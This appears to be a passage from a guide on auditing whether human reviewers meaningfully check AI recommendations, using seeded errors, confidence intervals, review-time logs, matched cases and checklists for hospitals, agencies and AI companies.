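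This distinction helps to interpret the effect of changing a screen. In the *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* experiment, explanations raised the overall score without making people measurably better at telling right advice from wrong. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that two designs can produce equal accuracy even though one has shifted people's threshold. It reports that systems that help people test hypotheses left the threshold about where it was without AI.

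Signal detection needs more data than most hospitals will have for one person. The simple version also assumes that both kinds of suspicion follow normal curves of the same width. The method is more useful for comparing two screens or two working arrangements than for grading Dr Lind.

### Seeded errors

Calculating any of these figures requires knowing which recommendations were wrong. A hospital can arrange this by deliberately placing wrong recommendations, called seeded errors, among right ones. The ICO's toolkit suggests a similar test called "mystery shopping", in which the organisation supplies misleading information to check that human review is meaningful.

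The hospital attaches wrong recommendations to some old scans whose outcomes it knows. These should be mistakes the software has really made, such as boxes around scars, because absurd ones are too easy to catch. The radiologist reviews the scans on her usual screen and at her usual speed. The test should also include plenty of right recommendations, or she could get full marks by rejecting everything. The hospital should decide beforehand what counts as catching an error. For example, she hasn't caught a wrongly boxed scar if she rejects the advice only because she misread the woman's age.

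If a fifth of the recommendations are wrong, the reviewer will soon become suspicious and check more carefully than usual. Testing at a realistic rate of 2% takes longer, because the hospital needs 1,000 cases to include 20 seeded errors.

A hospital that tests radiologists by giving them false AI advice should not attach that advice to a current patient's scan. A second doctor could stand by to correct any error the radiologist missed, but he might miss it too, and the patient would bear the risk without having agreed to it. Old scans avoid that danger as long as the system can't send a letter or change a record because of them. Reviewing them still takes time that radiologists could spend on waiting patients, so the hospital should schedule the test as part of the workload.

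Reviewers also deserve some protection. A test requires some concealment because it fails if they know which advice is false. Chanda and colleagues didn't tell physicians in the invitation that some of CORA's answers were wrong, but the physicians had consented to a study and could withdraw, and the questions involved no real patients. A hospital can tell its radiologists that it will test them during the year without announcing the dates, and decide in advance who will see individual results. If it punishes them for their results, they have a reason to reject any doubtful advice whenever they suspect a test.

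Other organisations can do this more easily. A benefits agency can use closed files, and a software team can test approvals in an isolated copy of its system, where a destructive command does no damage.

Small tests give very uncertain answers. The table shows the range of true catch rates that would be compatible with each result.

| Seeded errors caught | Catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
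| 16 of 20 | 80% | 58% to 92% |
| 80 of 100 | 80% | 71% to 87% |
| 320 of 400 | 80% | 76% to 84% |

Twenty seeded errors are enough to identify a very poor reviewer but too few to rank two competent ones. A radiologist who catches 16 of the 20 might catch little more than half of such errors in the long run, or more than nine in ten. If a colleague catches 12, chance could easily explain the difference. Even someone who catches all 20 might miss about one error in six in the long run.

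A hospital can combine results from ten radiologists to get 200 decisions, enough for a fair estimate of the whole service. But if all ten saw the same 20 errors, the estimate still depends heavily on how difficult those errors were.

### When nobody knows the right answer

Seeding doesn't work for the lung clot case, because nobody can say which dose would have been wrong. The same is true of many decisions about fairness. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) point out that fairness has several definitions that can't all be satisfied at once. Without an agreed right answer, an auditor can only judge how the reviewer reached the decision.

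He could ask two senior doctors to read Dr Parker's record and say whether she had the relevant facts, whether she had asked what the patient feared most, and whether her reason supports her choice. They should do this before they learn what happened to the patient, because a later bleed can make any dose of blood thinner look careless. If the two doctors disagree about most records, their verdicts reflect their own differences more than the quality of Dr Parker's decisions.

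An agency can also use matched cases, giving comparable caseworkers the same file and the same fraud warning, with a local name on some copies and a foreign name on others. The name shouldn't change the decision, whether or not the family committed fraud, so the agency doesn't need to know the right answer to run the test. This can reveal unequal treatment, but not whether the caseworkers are too strict with everyone.

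### What review time and opened files show

Review times and opened files are easy to measure because the software records them automatically and nobody needs to know the right answer. A very short time can rule out a proper review. If it takes at least 20 seconds to open and read a pathology report, a radiologist who signed after three seconds didn't read it during that review. A long time is much weaker evidence that she did read it, since she may have been on the telephone. If managers set a minimum time, some people will wait until it has passed and then click.

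Opening a file shows that a radiologist could reach the evidence, but not that she understood it or gave it any weight. She may also leave a file unopened without being neglectful, for example because she remembers the patient's biopsy from a meeting the day before.

It still helps to log separately whether the reviewer opened the evidence or only the AI's explanation. In an experiment in her thesis, Sun found that people who said they relied more on the AI used its explanations more often and the underlying evidence less often. The correlation with using explanations was small (0.26), and it doesn't show which caused which. But a radiologist who opens every explanation and never a pathology report may be reading the AI's argument without checking it.

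Review time and records of which files were opened are therefore most useful for choosing which sign-offs to examine. An auditor who can check 30 sign-offs could select the 20 fastest approvals in which nobody opened any evidence, and 10 others at random.

### What organisations have published

Recent findings from a UK regulator, the ICO, show why a service needs to look at different kinds of decision separately. Its *meaningful human involvement* found that, where employers used automated tools to score job applicants, hiring managers weighed the scores, profiles and answers of successful candidates but could reject low-scoring ones with a click. An average over all applicants would hide this difference, even though the people nobody properly considered were the ones who didn't get the job. The findings are qualitative and don't show how often this happens. In a draft impact assessment,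 the ICO (2026) also cites evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

Anthropic's test with planted dangerous commands comes closer to measuring review with seeded errors, although the testers were not reviewing their own work. AI companies have also had outsiders seed failures to test their automated monitors, but *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) says nobody has yet run or published a comparable test of the people who handle what those monitors flag.

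### Checklist for a single sign-off

A checklist takes little effort, but a service can satisfy it even if review doesn't work. Langer, Lazar and Baum's possible items include whether the reviewer has had training and whether there is a stop button. A hospital could tick both without knowing whether anyone catches errors. They also warn that an organisation can defend almost any arrangement after the fact as the best possible one. Testing whether people catch errors is more convincing but takes more work, so they suggest combining the two, with tests where a checklist doesn't give a clear answer.

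The questions below therefore ask for evidence. An auditor can use the first list for one decision, and should leave the outcome until last.

| Question | Where to look |
|---|---|
| Did the reviewer record her own view before the advice appeared? | Locked first entry and its time |
| What exactly did she see? | Saved screen, explanation and software version |
| Which fact could have changed the decision, and could she reach it? | The case file, and her access rights on that day |
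| Did she check that fact, or already know it? | Opened files, her reason, and a conversation with her if these leave doubt |
| Does her reason fit this case and answer the strongest point against her decision? | Reason field, compared with the evidence |
| Did she have enough time, and was she fit to concentrate? | Time stamps, caseload and length of shift |
| Could she refuse, and would her refusal have taken effect? | System settings, and what happened after earlier refusals |
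| Did she stand to gain or lose by one of the answers? | Targets, pay and extra paperwork |
| What happened afterwards? | Outcome, read only after the auditor has answered the other questions |

### Checklist for a whole service

A service needs people who look beyond individual cases. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into at least three layers. A radiologist corrects individual reports as they arrive, developers or managers look for patterns across many cases and change the system or the work, and compliance staff enforce the rules. In the paper's brain-scan example, a senior radiologist audits decisions and a clinical safety officer watches for changes in the software's performance.

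They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) similarly expects effective oversight to have a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes". A service should therefore be able to answer these questions with figures wherever a right answer exists.

| Question | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|
| How often is the software wrong, and in which kinds of case? | Local test results, separated by type of case |
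| What share of wrong recommendations do reviewers catch, and what share of right ones do they reject? | Seeded errors and known outcomes, with 95% intervals, reported separately for each type of advice |
| Does the advice correct reviewers' errors more often than it causes new ones? | First and final answers, with both of Schemmer and colleagues' measures |
| Who finds the errors that reviewers and software share? | Independent checks on a random sample of agreements |
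| Are decisions with review better than the software's alone? | Accuracy and harm for both, on the same cases |
| Does review work equally well for everyone? | Catch rates by group, and matched cases with different names |
| Is the workload possible? | Minimum time for a real check, multiplied by the number of cases |
| Do the written reasons mean anything? | Results of the matching test |
| Does a filter hide cases from reviewers? | Errors found in a random sample of unflagged cases |
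| Can someone stop the software, and has anyone tried? | Name of the person on each shift, and results of a drill |
| When does the service test again? | Fixed dates, plus a new test after software updates or major changes in staff |
| Who must act on a bad result? | A named person, a deadline, and what changed after the last test |
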